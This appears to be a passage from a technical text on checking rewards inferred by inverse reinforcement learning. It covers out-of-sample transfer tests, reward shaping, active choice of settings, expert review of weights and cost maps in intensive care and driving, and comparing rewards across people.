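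The right-hand side describes a mother with no benefit, but with *b* more in other income and *b* less in wages. For example, a mother with €100 of other income, a possible wage of €300 and a benefit of €80 faces the same choice as a mother without the benefit who has €180 and could earn €220. Each can spend €400 if she works and €180 if she doesn't. If the data include enough mothers in the second position, the analyst can look at how many of them work. But if working mothers keep part of the benefit, the new budget no longer has the same form as the old one, so the analyst needs a model of what mothers want.

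Reward models have a mixed record against other forecasting models. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes two earlier comparisons. When a firm offered older workers a bonus to retire in 1982, a model that assumed workers plan ahead forecast the departures better than a purely statistical model. But when economists forecast young men's later occupations, a planning model did better for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs.

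### Paying families to send children to school

In the autumn of 1998, a Mexican programme called PROGRESA began paying poor rural families whose children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of a family's income, and were mostly for schooling.

Todd and Wolpin wanted to know whether they could have predicted the effect without seeing any family that received the money. State schools charged no fees, so the data contained no variation in the price of schooling, and Todd and Wolpin used variation in children's wages instead. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, so a payment for attendance works like a cut in the child's wage.

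In their simplest version, a family values attendance at *α* pesos on average, with random variation of standard deviation *σ*. The child could earn *w*, and the family chooses school if it values attendance more than the lost wage. With normally distributed variation, a payment of *b* changes the probability of attendance from

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha-w}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{to}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha+b-w}{\sigma}\right)$$

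where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A child who could earn 9,000 pesos and attracts a payment of 3,000 should therefore attend as often as a child who could earn 6,000 and attracts none. An analyst who has estimated *α* and *σ* from families with different wages can predict the effect of any payment.

The full model is much richer. Each year a couple decides whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, works for pay. The couple takes into account the effects on the rest of their lives. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to landless families in the control villages, and to similar families in the programme villages before the payments began. They then forecast attendance in the programme villages in 1998:

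| Children in programme villages, 1998 | Actual attendance | Predicted attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–13 | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 57.3% | 51.3% |
| Boys aged 12–13 | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 61.2% | 65.6% |

For ages 12 to 15 together, they report that the predicted and actual rates differed by less than one percentage point for both sexes. (For girls, the figures in the table imply a gap of nearly three points, given the number of children in each row.)

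Attendance was already high without the payments, so predicting the size of the change is a harder test than predicting attendance itself. For girls, the experiment measured an increase of 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the comparison. One of the model's forecasts was 10.1, and the others were slightly below the range. For boys, the model predicted about as large an increase as for girls, but the measured increase was smaller and usually not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a forecast of no change might have done as well.

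The model overestimated the effect of payments on boys' attendance, but it also tended to predict attendance a few points too low without payments. These errors offset each other, so its prediction of boys' attendance with payments was almost exactly right. The overestimate may partly be bad luck, since the programme raised attendance by similar amounts for boys and girls in the full sample, which includes families with land.

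Forecasts were worst for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The model overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the measured effects for this small group were imprecise. The payments were largest in the grades these children would have entered next. The model also overestimated working children's wages by about 10% for boys and 28% for girls, which matters because the model uses wages to predict the effect of the payments.

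This is good evidence that families trade schooling against money roughly as the model describes, at least for girls, but much weaker evidence that the model describes particular groups of children correctly.

### A new railway and new school choices

The best-known early transfer test used BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit system. Before it opened in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues recorded how a sample of people travelled and fitted a softmax model to their choices. They predicted how the same people would travel once BART was running, then compared the predictions with their actual trips. The model could predict demand for a railway that didn't exist yet because it had weights on features such as time and cost, and could treat the railway as a new combination of those features. Data on how often people chose the bus or the car would not have been enough by itself.

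Pathak and Shi quote McFadden as saying in 2001 that the forecasts were "quite accurate", especially compared with the official forecast of 1973. He added that his team had been lucky, given the standard errors. If those errors were wide, a correct model could easily have missed and a wrong one could have come as close, so the small forecast error is weaker evidence for the weights than it seems.

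Pathak and Shi believe their study was the first since BART to publish such forecasts before a reform and then check them. Until 2013, Boston was split into three zones, and families ranked the schools in their zone and a few others. From 2014, each family got its own list based on its address and the quality of nearby schools. A typical applicant to K1, the earlier of two kindergarten grades, lost about 16 of 25 schools and gained two or three. The city assigns places with an algorithm under which families gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, so their rankings should show what they want.

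Pathak and Shi fitted a softmax model with features such as distance, test scores and whether a sibling attended the school, and a second version in which the weights vary between families. They compared these with a rule that has no fitted weights. It assumes children stay at their current school if they have one, then prefer a sibling's school, then a suitable language programme, then a school in a higher quality tier, and finally a closer school. For each of 14 neighbourhoods, they forecast the chance of getting a place at a good school, the average distance to school and the number of children left without a place.

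In K1, the softmax models beat the simple rule. In K2, the next grade, the rule did about as well as the models, and slightly better on two of the three outcomes. Judged by the K2 results alone, inferring preferences had little benefit.

However, Pathak and Shi also had to forecast who would apply. They predicted too few continuing K2 pupils, too many new applicants in both grades and too many K2 pupils learning English, partly because the city had changed its language test. When they repeated the forecasts with the actual applicants and the old weights, the softmax models predicted distance and access to good schools better than the simple rule did in both grades, and predicted the number of children without places about as well. The simple rule had done well in K2 because its errors about choices happened to cancel the errors about applicants.

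Refitting the weights to families' choices after the reform barely improved the predictions, so preferences seem to have been stable. The rule, by contrast, predicted that more than half of families would rank a school in the top quality tier first, but fewer than 35% did.

The errors in forecasting applicants could still have affected the city's decision. Pathak and Shi compared the plans Boston had considered, using a softmax model fitted to the new choices as their reference. The model fitted to the old choices reversed 5% of the comparisons between plans when it used the actual applicants, and 16% when it used the forecast ones. The simple rule reversed nearly a third. This test favours the softmax model, though, because the reference is also a softmax model. Boston adopted only one plan, so nobody knows how the others would have turned out.

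The study also does not include a flexible imitation model, and Pathak and Shi acknowledge that a method that doesn't model preferences might have predicted better. The study shows that a model with preferences can beat a crude rule after a large change, but not that inferring preferences was necessary for the forecast.

### Testing new prices for serialised fiction

Lee, Sudhir and Wang's simulations of new pricing rules for serialised fiction are forecasts. They become a transfer test if a platform adopts one of the rules and someone compares the forecast with what readers do.

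A platform could run the test much as the Mexican government did. It could offer a random half of new readers free access after a wait, fit the reward to the other half's behaviour, and forecast how many in the first half will pay, wait or give up. Random assignment would make the two groups alike on average, so the analyst wouldn't need to forecast which readers arrive. He would still have to assume that authors don't change how they write to suit the new rule.

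A price cut would be an easier test than a waiting rule. If the analyst knows how much readers mind paying, a price cut changes the reward of an existing action by a known amount. Waiting is a new action that moves the reader to another occasion, so an analyst who has wrongly set the reward for stopping to zero on every occasion could misjudge how attractive waiting is.

### What a single change can reveal

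A change helps the analyst choose between rewards only if they predict different behaviour after it. Rewards that differ only by shaping make the same predictions about closures and new payments of known value. PROGRESA mostly added a payment to an existing action, so its results support the inferred trade-off between schooling and money, but shaped versions of the same reward would have predicted nearly the same attendance. In Boston, each family made a single ranking, so there were no later steps for shaping to move reward between. Neither study changed where an existing action leads, as diverting a road would.

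The economists Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues worked out in 2021 which predictions an analyst can make without knowing the full reward. When part of a reward changes proportionally, the prediction can depend on which reward the analyst chose. Suppose the bakery starts closing on random days and the driver's reward for passing it halves. The bakery reward then predicts that she takes road A with probability 0.731. The trees reward gives no points for passing the bakery, so its prediction stays at 0.881.

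A diversion does better because it separates two things that always went together. Write *r*(A) − *r*(B) for how much more she likes road A than road B, and *r*(X) − *r*(Y) for how much more she likes junction X than junction Y. With *μ* = 1, the logarithm of her odds of taking road A before the diversion gives

$$[r(A)-r(B)]+[r(X)-r(Y)]=\log\frac{0.881}{0.119}=2$$

After the change, both roads lead to Y, so the log-odds of her taking road A equal *r*(A) − *r*(B). If she takes road A half the time, this difference is 0 and the junction accounts for the full 2 points. If she takes it 73.1% of the time, the difference is 1, so the road and the junction account for 1 point each.

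Cao and colleagues in 2021, and Paul Rolland and colleagues in 2022, generalised this idea. Suppose the analyst knows the person's exact policy in two settings with dynamics *p*₁ and *p*₂. A shaping term built from *h*₁ remains undetectable only if some *h*₂ produces the same change in the reward in the second setting:

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)h_1(s')-h_1(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}p_2(s'\mid s,a)h_2(s')-h_2(s)$$

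for every state and action. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the same constant everywhere, the equation always holds, and the only effect is to add a constant to every reward. If there are no other solutions, the two settings identify the reward up to that constant. On a continuing network with 1,000 states and three actions in each, this gives 3,000 equations in 2,000 unknowns. The analyst needs 1,999 of the equations to be independent, which is called a rank condition, and he can check it before collecting any data.

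On a real road network, though, a single diversion usually adds very little information. Every other road leads where it did before, so choosing *h*₁ = *h*₂ satisfies all the equations except the one for the diverted road, which only requires *h* to be equal at the road's old and new ends. Of the 1,000 numbers that shaping leaves free, at least 999 remain free. The analyst can learn from the driver's response to one diversion whether she cares about the bakery, but he learns almost nothing about the rest of the map.

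### Why two slightly different settings are not enough

The rank condition assumes the analyst knows the policies exactly. With a limited number of trips, two settings can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to help.

Imagine that instead of diverting road A permanently, the council diverts it on a random 1% of mornings, and the driver only finds out after she has chosen. Before the roadworks her log-odds were 2. If she only likes the bakery, they are now 1.98, because she has a 99% chance of passing it. In general, the analyst can calculate

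$$r(X)-r(Y)=\frac{\text{log-odds before}-\text{log-odds after}}{0.01}$$

so the two settings identify the value of the bakery in principle. But dividing by 0.01 also multiplies any error in the log-odds by 100. Even if the analyst knew the original log-odds exactly, he would need about 375,000 mornings to estimate the value of the bakery with a standard error of 0.5. After a permanent diversion, 16 mornings would do.

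In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour measured how different two settings are, as well as checking whether they satisfy the rank condition. Their measure uses the angles between the sets of reward changes that each setting leaves undetected. If the angles are small, nearly the same changes are hard to detect in both settings, so the analyst needs far more data.

### Choosing the settings

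An experimenter who can choose the settings should pick ones that help distinguish between rewards that fit the behaviour seen so far. Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh showed in 2017 that a learner that chooses the tasks can identify a person's reward if it sees the person's full policy in each task. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a limited number of demonstrations instead.

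They calculate how much each available setting would reveal about each combination of reward weights. When outcomes are certain and *μ* = 1, this is the variance, across the trips a person might take, of

$$v_1F_1(\tau)+v_2F_2(\tau)+\dots+v_kF_k(\tau)$$

where *F*ₖ(*τ*) is the total of feature *k* over trip *τ* and the *v*s describe the combination. In the two-road example, let the features be "passes X" and "uses road A". To learn the difference between the two weights, set *v* to 1 and −1. On the original roads, every trip has both features or neither, so the total is always 0 and its variance is 0. After the diversion, the total is −1 on road A and 0 on road B. If she takes each road half the time, the variance is 0.25, and her trips start to reveal the difference.

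The method first tries each setting to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the setting that would add the most information to what the learner already has. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the error in the available settings shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many settings there are.

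They tested the method on simulated tasks with 20 states and 5 actions, with ten settings available for learning. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss of true reward across 1,000 new settings. In one version the ten settings all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other they differed unevenly. Lower scores are better:

| What the method learned from | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
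|---|---|---|
| Reward from actively chosen settings | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward from each setting in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one setting | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Imitation of behaviour in one setting | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The active method in the table skips the first phase. The version with the proofs did slightly worse, at 2.93 and 13.63.

The last two rows show that a reward does not always transfer better than a policy. When the learner saw only one setting, the inferred reward did worse in new settings than copying the behaviour. It did better than copying when the learner saw several settings, and choosing those settings well helped a lot only when they differed unevenly.

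In another experiment with 100 mazes, the active method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes, where walls block every goal. The simulated person wanders at random in these mazes, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another.

All the people in these experiments were simulated, followed the softmax model exactly and had rewards built from features the learner knew. Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantees still hold if people depart from the model, but with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal their behaviour is. A council also can't reroute traffic just to learn what one driver wants. A driving simulator could easily vary the roads, and a fiction platform could vary prices and waiting times. A hospital couldn't ethically vary treatments to learn about its clinicians, though it could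 show them simulated patients.

### Changes unlike the one tested

After checking their model against PROGRESA, Todd and Wolpin used it to redesign the programme. Nearly all young children attended school anyway, so they simulated removing the payments for the early grades and raising the later ones by 43%, which kept the cost the same. The model predicted that girls would complete 0.14 more years of school than under the original programme, and boys 0.11 more. The experiment offered only one schedule of payments, so it can't directly confirm these predictions, but its results lend them some support because the redesign changes the same kind of payment to the same kind of family.

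The evidence gives less support to predictions about a whole childhood. According to Todd and Wolpin's later survey, the model predicted that 19.8% of girls and 22.8% of boys would finish ninth grade without the payments. Among 16- to 20-year-olds in 1997, before the programme, the actual figures were close to 31% for both. Forecasts one year ahead had been much closer, but small errors each year can add up over nine years of school.

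Villin and colleagues show that more demonstrations reduce only part of the error in a new setting. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the earlier settings revealed. If the driver has only faced tolls and closures, recording more of these trips won't show how she would respond to a diversion.

A change can also alter what people want. In Todd and Wolpin's welfare example, some mothers may feel ashamed to claim the benefit. The analyst can add a penalty *φ* for claiming it, but the choices of mothers who never had the offer don't show how large *φ* is, so he can instead estimate it from mothers who could claim the benefit and don't, and then test the model on mothers without the offer. This requires the programme to exist already, so he gives up the original aim of predicting its effect in advance.

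Todd and Wolpin avoided the problem in Mexico by assuming that families cared about the payment only as money. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago modelled the same programme, but fitted their model to data from both the control and the programme villages. They could therefore allow for a direct effect of taking part, but had no programme families left for an out-of-sample test.

Boston also changed how it presented schools to parents and began showing each school's quality tier. Pathak and Shi found that families chose top-tier schools about as often as their model predicted from earlier choices, even though the new presentation could have changed what parents noticed. Preferences may be less stable elsewhere. A driver might resent paying for a road that used to be free and avoid it more than the euro alone would explain. If the analyst had also overestimated how much she minds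 the extra minutes on the other road, the two errors could cancel and the forecast would look right.

An incorrect inferred reward can also pass this test if the person makes the same mistakes before and after the change. A driver who always overestimates delays on the motorway will probably still overestimate them after the toll changes, so an analyst could forecast her trips correctly while misunderstanding why she makes them.

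## Having experts inspect reward weights and cost maps

The checks so far compare an inferred reward with what people did. An analyst can also show the reward itself to people who know the task, such as transport planners or intensive care doctors, and ask whether it makes sense. A reward that looks right to them has what psychologists call face validity.

### What the experts see

| What the analyst shows | Example | What the analyst asks |
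|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | −0.2 per minute, −0.8 per euro | Does each feature push choices in the right direction? |
| Trade-off ratios | €15 to save an hour | Would people like these accept that exchange? |
| A cost map | The inferred cost of every street | Is any place too cheap or too expensive? |
| High- and low-reward cases | The ten best and ten worst trips | Would you put them in this order? |

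Ratios are usually easier to judge than weights. Few planners have an opinion on whether a weight of −0.2 per minute is right, but most know roughly what commuters will pay to save an hour. Experts can also rank trips without knowing anything about the model, but the trips should share a start and a destination, because reward shaping can change how trips between different places compare.

Some experts may not find rewards a natural way to describe decisions. *Explaining by Imitating* (2023) reports a survey of nine clinicians from four countries. Seven preferred a description based on decision boundaries, which mark where someone switches from one action to another, over one based on a reward function. This doesn't show that either description was more accurate, but experts will probably miss errors in a format they find hard to read.

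### Ventilation and sedation in intensive care

Doctors must decide when to take a patient off a mechanical ventilator. Waiting too long raises costs, and stopping too early can cause complications. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used Bayesian IRL to infer how doctors weigh such concerns. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They kept 707 admissions in which an adult spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, received the sedative propofol and survived to leave the hospital. They fitted the reward to 566 of these admissions and tested it on the other 141. In their model, a doctor decides every ten minutes whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of propofol to give.

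The reward has seven terms, which Yu and colleagues designed with guidance from clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the seven add up to 1. For comparison, they also computed policies for equal weights and for three sets of random weights, one of which is in the last column:

| Reward term | Inferred | Equal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
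| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood pH within limits | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for sudden changes in these | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Penalty for being off it with unsafe oxygen readings | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
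| Penalty for going back on the ventilator | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| *Agreement with doctors on ventilation* | 99.7% | 99.6% | 35.5% |
| *Agreement on ventilation and sedation together* | 53.9% | 53.5% | 14.1% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and the cost of extra time on the ventilator. They interpreted the weights themselves and do not report having clinicians review them.

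*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a later review by Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), gives the ventilation figures as 99.6% for the inferred reward and 99.7% for equal weights. The original study has them the other way round, as in the table. The difference is too small to matter, and Riachi and colleagues explain that even 99.7% is unimpressive because doctors rarely change whether a patient is on a ventilator. A model can therefore agree with them almost all the time without predicting any of the changes. The test data contained about 150,000 steps from 141 patients. If each patient went on the ventilator once and came off once, a rule that always leaves the ventilator as it is would match 99.8% of the actions.

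The agreement figures also give little reason to prefer the inferred weights to equal ones. Riachi and colleagues suggest that a wide range of weights may lead to similar policies because the terms are correlated. For instance, taking a patient off the ventilator too early disturbs the vital signs and can also lead to more hours on the ventilator. Age, heart rate and breathing rate had the most influence on the policy with both the inferred and the equal weights, so this finding, which Yu and colleagues offer as a further argument, doesn't depend on the inferred reward.

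Researchers have recently paid more attention to whose decisions they use to infer a reward. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) infer a reward from intensive care data, remove the treatment records that differ most from what other clinicians do, and infer the reward again. Reviewers may find the priorities in the second reward more familiar simply because the unusual decisions were removed.

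### Cost maps learned from driving

On a cost map, an expert can see at a glance whether a wall has a high cost and a footpath a low one. *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) is an early large example. Over a year, 13 people drove a golf cart with laser scanners around the pedestrian areas of Milton Keynes, producing over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each. The researchers trained neural networks to turn a scan of a 25-metre square into a cost for every 25-centimetre cell.

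They noted that there is no ground truth for such costs, so they added a test that needs none. Every route that a person drove must have been free of collisions. The researchers invented other routes that ran into obstacles, set a cost limit low enough to exclude all of these, and counted how many of the real routes the limit also excluded:

| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood of held-out routes (lower is better) | Safe routes wrongly excluded |
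|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 69.35 | 47.1% |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 20.6% |
| Designed by hand | 78.13 | 44.1% |

The pooling network summarises neighbouring cells, which loses some detail. It predicted routes about as well as the standard network, and the researchers thought its map handled distant, sparsely scanned ground better because it was smoother. But it excluded every real route at the safe limit. Someone choosing between the two networks' maps by eye could easily have picked the worse one.

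Looking at the maps did reveal other problems. All the learned maps blurred the costs around obstacles, probably because people mostly drive in the middle of a path and so provide little information about its edges. A follow-up study, *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016), found that the learned maps showed extra obstacles starting about 13 metres away. The recorded routes in that study were only that long, so the network had no examples of anyone driving further.

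The follow-up study first trained a network to copy the hand-designed map and then refined it with IRL. The researchers compared the maps at stairs, slopes, bollards and underpasses. The hand-designed rule relied on large differences in height, so it could wrongly block slopes and underpasses but miss stairs. The refined network marked slopes as passable and stairs as impassable, and drew sharper edges around obstacles. These differences were visible in the maps but barely affected the negative log-likelihood, which improved only from 47.5 to 46.8. But the researchers chose and judged the scenes themselves. The network also began as a copy of an engineer's map, which partly explains why its maps look right to engineers.

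*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) relies less on appearance. It treats terrain as having no single correct cost, because the cost depends on the robot, the ground and the operator. The study ranks maps by the distance in metres between the routes planned on them and 356 routes that people drove. It also reports the ratio of the planned route's cost to the driven route's cost. For its own map the ratio was 0.93, so the driven routes were nearly optimal according to that map. The study does not use this ratio to rank maps, since each map supplies its own costs.

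### A recovered reward and a physician's instructions

When an expert has told the demonstrator what to do, the analyst can compare the inferred reward with those instructions instead of relying only on the behaviour. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, studied six patients with spinal cord injuries. Each patient sat on a force sensor while a physician told them which way to move, once with electrical stimulation of the spine and once without. The researchers inferred a reward from the movements and correlated it with an "ideal" reward, which was highest for moving exactly in the instructed direction.

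Of the 100 correlations in Li and Burdick's results, 51 are negative. For one patient who was told to move backward, the correlations were −0.98 without stimulation and −1.00 with it. The patient may have been unable to follow the instruction, but a nearly perfect negative correlation could also mean that someone reversed an axis. Li and Burdick conclude that stimulation affects patients differently in different directions, and leave the clinical interpretation to physicians.

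A physician could help before that stage. The researchers could remove the labels from the recovered rewards and ask the physician which instruction each one came from. With eight possible directions, random guessing would be right one time in eight. If the physician did no better, the rewards would be a poor basis for measuring a patient's recovery.

### Why a plausible picture can mislead

Shaping moves cost around a map without changing the policy. A planner might see a cost of 2 points at the bakery junction on one map and along road A on another, and find both reasonable. A map with bizarre costs might also predict the same trips as a sensible-looking one.

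The size of a weight depends on its units. The driver's weight on tolls, −0.8 per euro, looks four times as large as her weight on time, −0.2 per minute. If the analyst measures time in hours, the weight on time becomes −12 and looks 15 times as large as the weight on tolls, although her preferences haven't changed.

The same problem affects the ventilation study. The weight of 0.26 on vital signs counts at every step, while the 0.18 for taking a patient off the ventilator counts only once. The printed formula also uses each vital sign in its own units. If Yu and colleagues didn't rescale them, a heart rate that rises from 120 to 140, past the limit of 130, lowers the vital-signs score by about 1, while a blood pH that falls from a normal 7.4 to a life-threatening 7.0 lowers it by at most 0.1.

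Correlated features can give an estimated weight the wrong sign. If travel time and the number of traffic lights are so closely correlated that the standard error of the weight on time is as large as the weight, the driver will seem to prefer longer trips in about one dataset in six. An expert who sees this might reject the whole model when the analyst only needs more data, so the analyst should show the uncertainty as well as the weights.

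Experts often help choose the features, so almost any result looks sensible to them. If Yu and colleagues had obtained the random weights in the table, they could have reported that doctors care most about not taking patients off the ventilator while their oxygen readings are unsafe. Many doctors would probably have agreed, even though the policy for those weights matched only 14.1% of doctors' decisions.

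Reviewers can also explain away surprises. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), clinicians inspected treatment recommendations for low blood pressure. To learn why doctors had departed from the recommendations, the researchers read the notes on 50 patients. The notes contained plans but no reasons, so any explanation had to come from clinicians looking back at the cases. The researchers had written the rewards by hand, but the difficulty would be the same with inferred ones.

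Two of the three recommended policies gave no treatment to the patients with the lowest blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, and that the algorithm learned that treatment did them little good. A gap in the data is also a plausible explanation. Riachi and colleagues describe a study of sepsis in which an algorithm also recommended less treatment for the sickest patients. The records contained no severely ill patients who had gone without treatment, so the algorithm couldn't learn what happens when such patients go untreated.

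### Tools for viewing a reward

If shaping can make a simple reward look complicated, an analyst can try to undo it before showing the reward to anyone. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the shaping term *h* that makes the reward as simple as possible. One of their measures of simplicity is the average size of the rewards:

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma h(s')-h(s)\,\big|$$

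Here *s′* is the next situation, and the average is over possible steps. Minimising the average tends to push most rewards to zero, so the viewer only has to consider the few that remain. Another version is for finding rewards that change smoothly from one step to the next.

Jenner and Gleave tested their simplification method on a 10×10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. Adding shaping made the picture of this reward hard to understand, and the method recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on rewards that other algorithms had learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons, which stayed noisy and, in some cases, hard to understand. In a second task, the method removed shaping from the true reward cleanly, so Jenner and Gleave think the noise left in the learned rewards probably reflects real errors. That noise would then be useful to a reviewer,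 but they did not test whether people find more errors with the simplified pictures.

A simpler picture can still leave it unclear what the driver values. On the driver's original roads, 2 points for passing the bakery junction and 2 points for the road leading to it are equally simple, so this measure doesn't favor either. A planner who sees the points on the road may well attribute them to the trees. Jenner and Gleave let the reward depend on where an action leads, so their shaped rewards would still agree after a diversion. But to rely on that agreement, the analyst needs to know whether the points are for the road itself or for arriving at the junction, and the picture doesn't show this.

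A neural network has no short list of weights to read, so experts have to inspect it differently. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They trained a network to reproduce a known reward in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The network's outputs closely matched the true reward, but the saliency map showed that they depended little on the state before each move, which the network would need to determine where the goal had been.

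The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut. The agent covers the goal block when it reaches it, so the network could output 1 whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with situations that never occur in the task. When they deleted the goal, the network gave a reward near 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When there were two goals, it gave a reward near 0 even if the agent had just reached one of them.

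Despite this error, an agent trained on the faulty reward in the two-goal grid did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. But the first agent would fail badly if some object in the grid could remove the goals, because the faulty reward would encourage it to go to that object. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss problems and could give engineers a false sense of security. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that explanations based on the maps are often subjective and impossible to refute. It recommends using the maps to suggest hypotheses, which is how Michaud and colleagues used theirs.

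More recent tools explain a reward through whole trajectories. The method in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) works with any type of reward model. The paper also cites work on rewards built as decision trees, which are easier to read but can perform worse, and studies by Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of how well people understand explanations of linear rewards and how much mental effort the explanations take. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites work that uses IRL to probe the reward models behind language models, though the reward inferred this way would also need checking.

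### A stricter review

An analyst can make expert review harder to pass by asking each expert, before they see the results, to predict the sign of every weight, a range for every important ratio, and a few high-cost places on the map. These predictions also show how demanding the test is. If a planner expects commuters to value an hour at between €8 and €25, the fitted value of €15 passes, but a value of €24 would have passed too.

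The experts should work separately, without knowing what the analyst hopes to find. Ideally, they also had no part in choosing the features. The analyst mixes the fitted reward with decoys, which are false rewards in the same format. For a cost map, a decoy could come from drivers in another town or from trips with shuffled destinations. It should have the same colours, scale and smoothness as the fitted map, so that experts can't tell them apart by style.

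Suppose eight experts each see the fitted map and two decoys, and six pick the fitted one. If they were all guessing, the probability of six or more correct answers would be

$$\frac{\binom{8}{6}2^2+\binom{8}{7}2+\binom{8}{8}}{3^8}=\frac{129}{6561}\approx 0.02$$

so guessing is an unlikely explanation. The calculation assumes that the experts guess independently, however. If all eight simply prefer the map with the fewest red areas, they will all choose the same one, and it has a one in three chance of being the fitted map. Repeating the test with new maps and decoys for other parts of town would help to rule this out.

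With only eight experts, a failure is also weak evidence. Even if each had a 60% chance of recognising the fitted map, six or more would recognise it only about 32% of the time.

The analyst can learn more by making one decoy behaviourally equivalent to the fitted reward. Suppose the fitted map puts 2 points at the bakery, the equivalent map puts them along the tree-lined road, and the third map comes from other drivers. Four experts choose the bakery map, four choose the trees map and nobody chooses the third. If they were guessing, all eight would avoid the third map only about 4% of the time, so they probably recognise something about this driver's behaviour. But they show no sign of knowing why she takes road A. Their approval would support the claim that the reward predicts her trips on the existing roads, but not the claim about what motivates her.

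Eight experts could split evenly even if they were modestly able to tell the two maps apart. If each had a 70% chance of choosing the bakery map over the trees map, four or fewer would choose it about 19% of the time. If a larger group clearly preferred the bakery map, the analyst should ask why. An expert who has seen the driver buy bread there has evidence beyond her recorded trips, but one who just thinks that people like bakeries is only adding an assumption.

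### What experts catch that scores miss

Experts are most useful when they object to something specific, because the analyst can then check it. In the hypotension study, Zhang and colleagues added features and focused on patients whose blood pressure was below a set limit in response to feedback from clinicians. All three recommended policies had better estimated outcomes than current practice, so the question of withholding treatment from the sickest patients arose only when people looked at the recommendations as well as the scores.

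Experts can also spot coding and data errors. For example, the Google Maps model gave a large positive reward to a gated road in Nottingham. A local driver who saw that reward could have told the researchers that the gate was never closed.

The best reason to involve experts may be to catch unsafe trade-offs, which can matter most in situations too rare to affect an average score. In the ventilation study, each further ten-minute step on the ventilator has a weight of 0.28, and going back on the ventilator has a weight of 0.02. If both are costs, as Yu and colleagues describe them, the direct penalty for ten extra minutes equals the penalty for putting patients back on the ventilator 14 times. However, their printed formula gives the 0.28 a plus sign. If that isn't a misprint, the reward favours keeping patients on the ventilator, because each step on it earns 0.28 and each step off it earns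 only 0.12. An intensive care doctor would probably object to either version.

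## Comparing rewards across people, sessions and datasets

A reward that experts find sensible may still change when refitted to new data. The analyst can check this by repeating the fit on the same person at another time, on other people, or on a dataset from another place.

Comparing rewards across sessions, people and datasets tests different things. If the weights inferred from a driver's trips are similar in March and June, they capture something lasting about her behaviour, which a navigation company needs to personalise routes. If the weights are similar across drivers, a planner has some reason to apply one reward to residents whose trips he never recorded. If a second town's data reproduces the result, it probably doesn't come from quirks of the first town's roads or sensors. Similarity in one comparison doesn't imply similarity in another, since every driver could have stable preferences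 that differ from her neighbours'.

### Putting weights on the same scale

Two drivers choose between a toll road and a slower free road. The first has fitted weights of 2 on every ten minutes saved and 1 on every euro saved. The second has weights of 1 and 0.5. If the toll road saves ten minutes and costs €1, the first driver takes it with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.62.

The second driver's smaller weights could mean either that she minds delays and tolls half as much as the first driver or that her choices are twice as noisy. The analyst fixed the softmax scale *μ* at 1 for both drivers. If hers is really 2, her weights are also 2 and 1, and the two drivers want the same things. The analyst can't tell from their trips which explanation is right. Under either one, both drivers would pay €2 to save ten minutes, so the analyst should compare this ratio instead of the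 weights.

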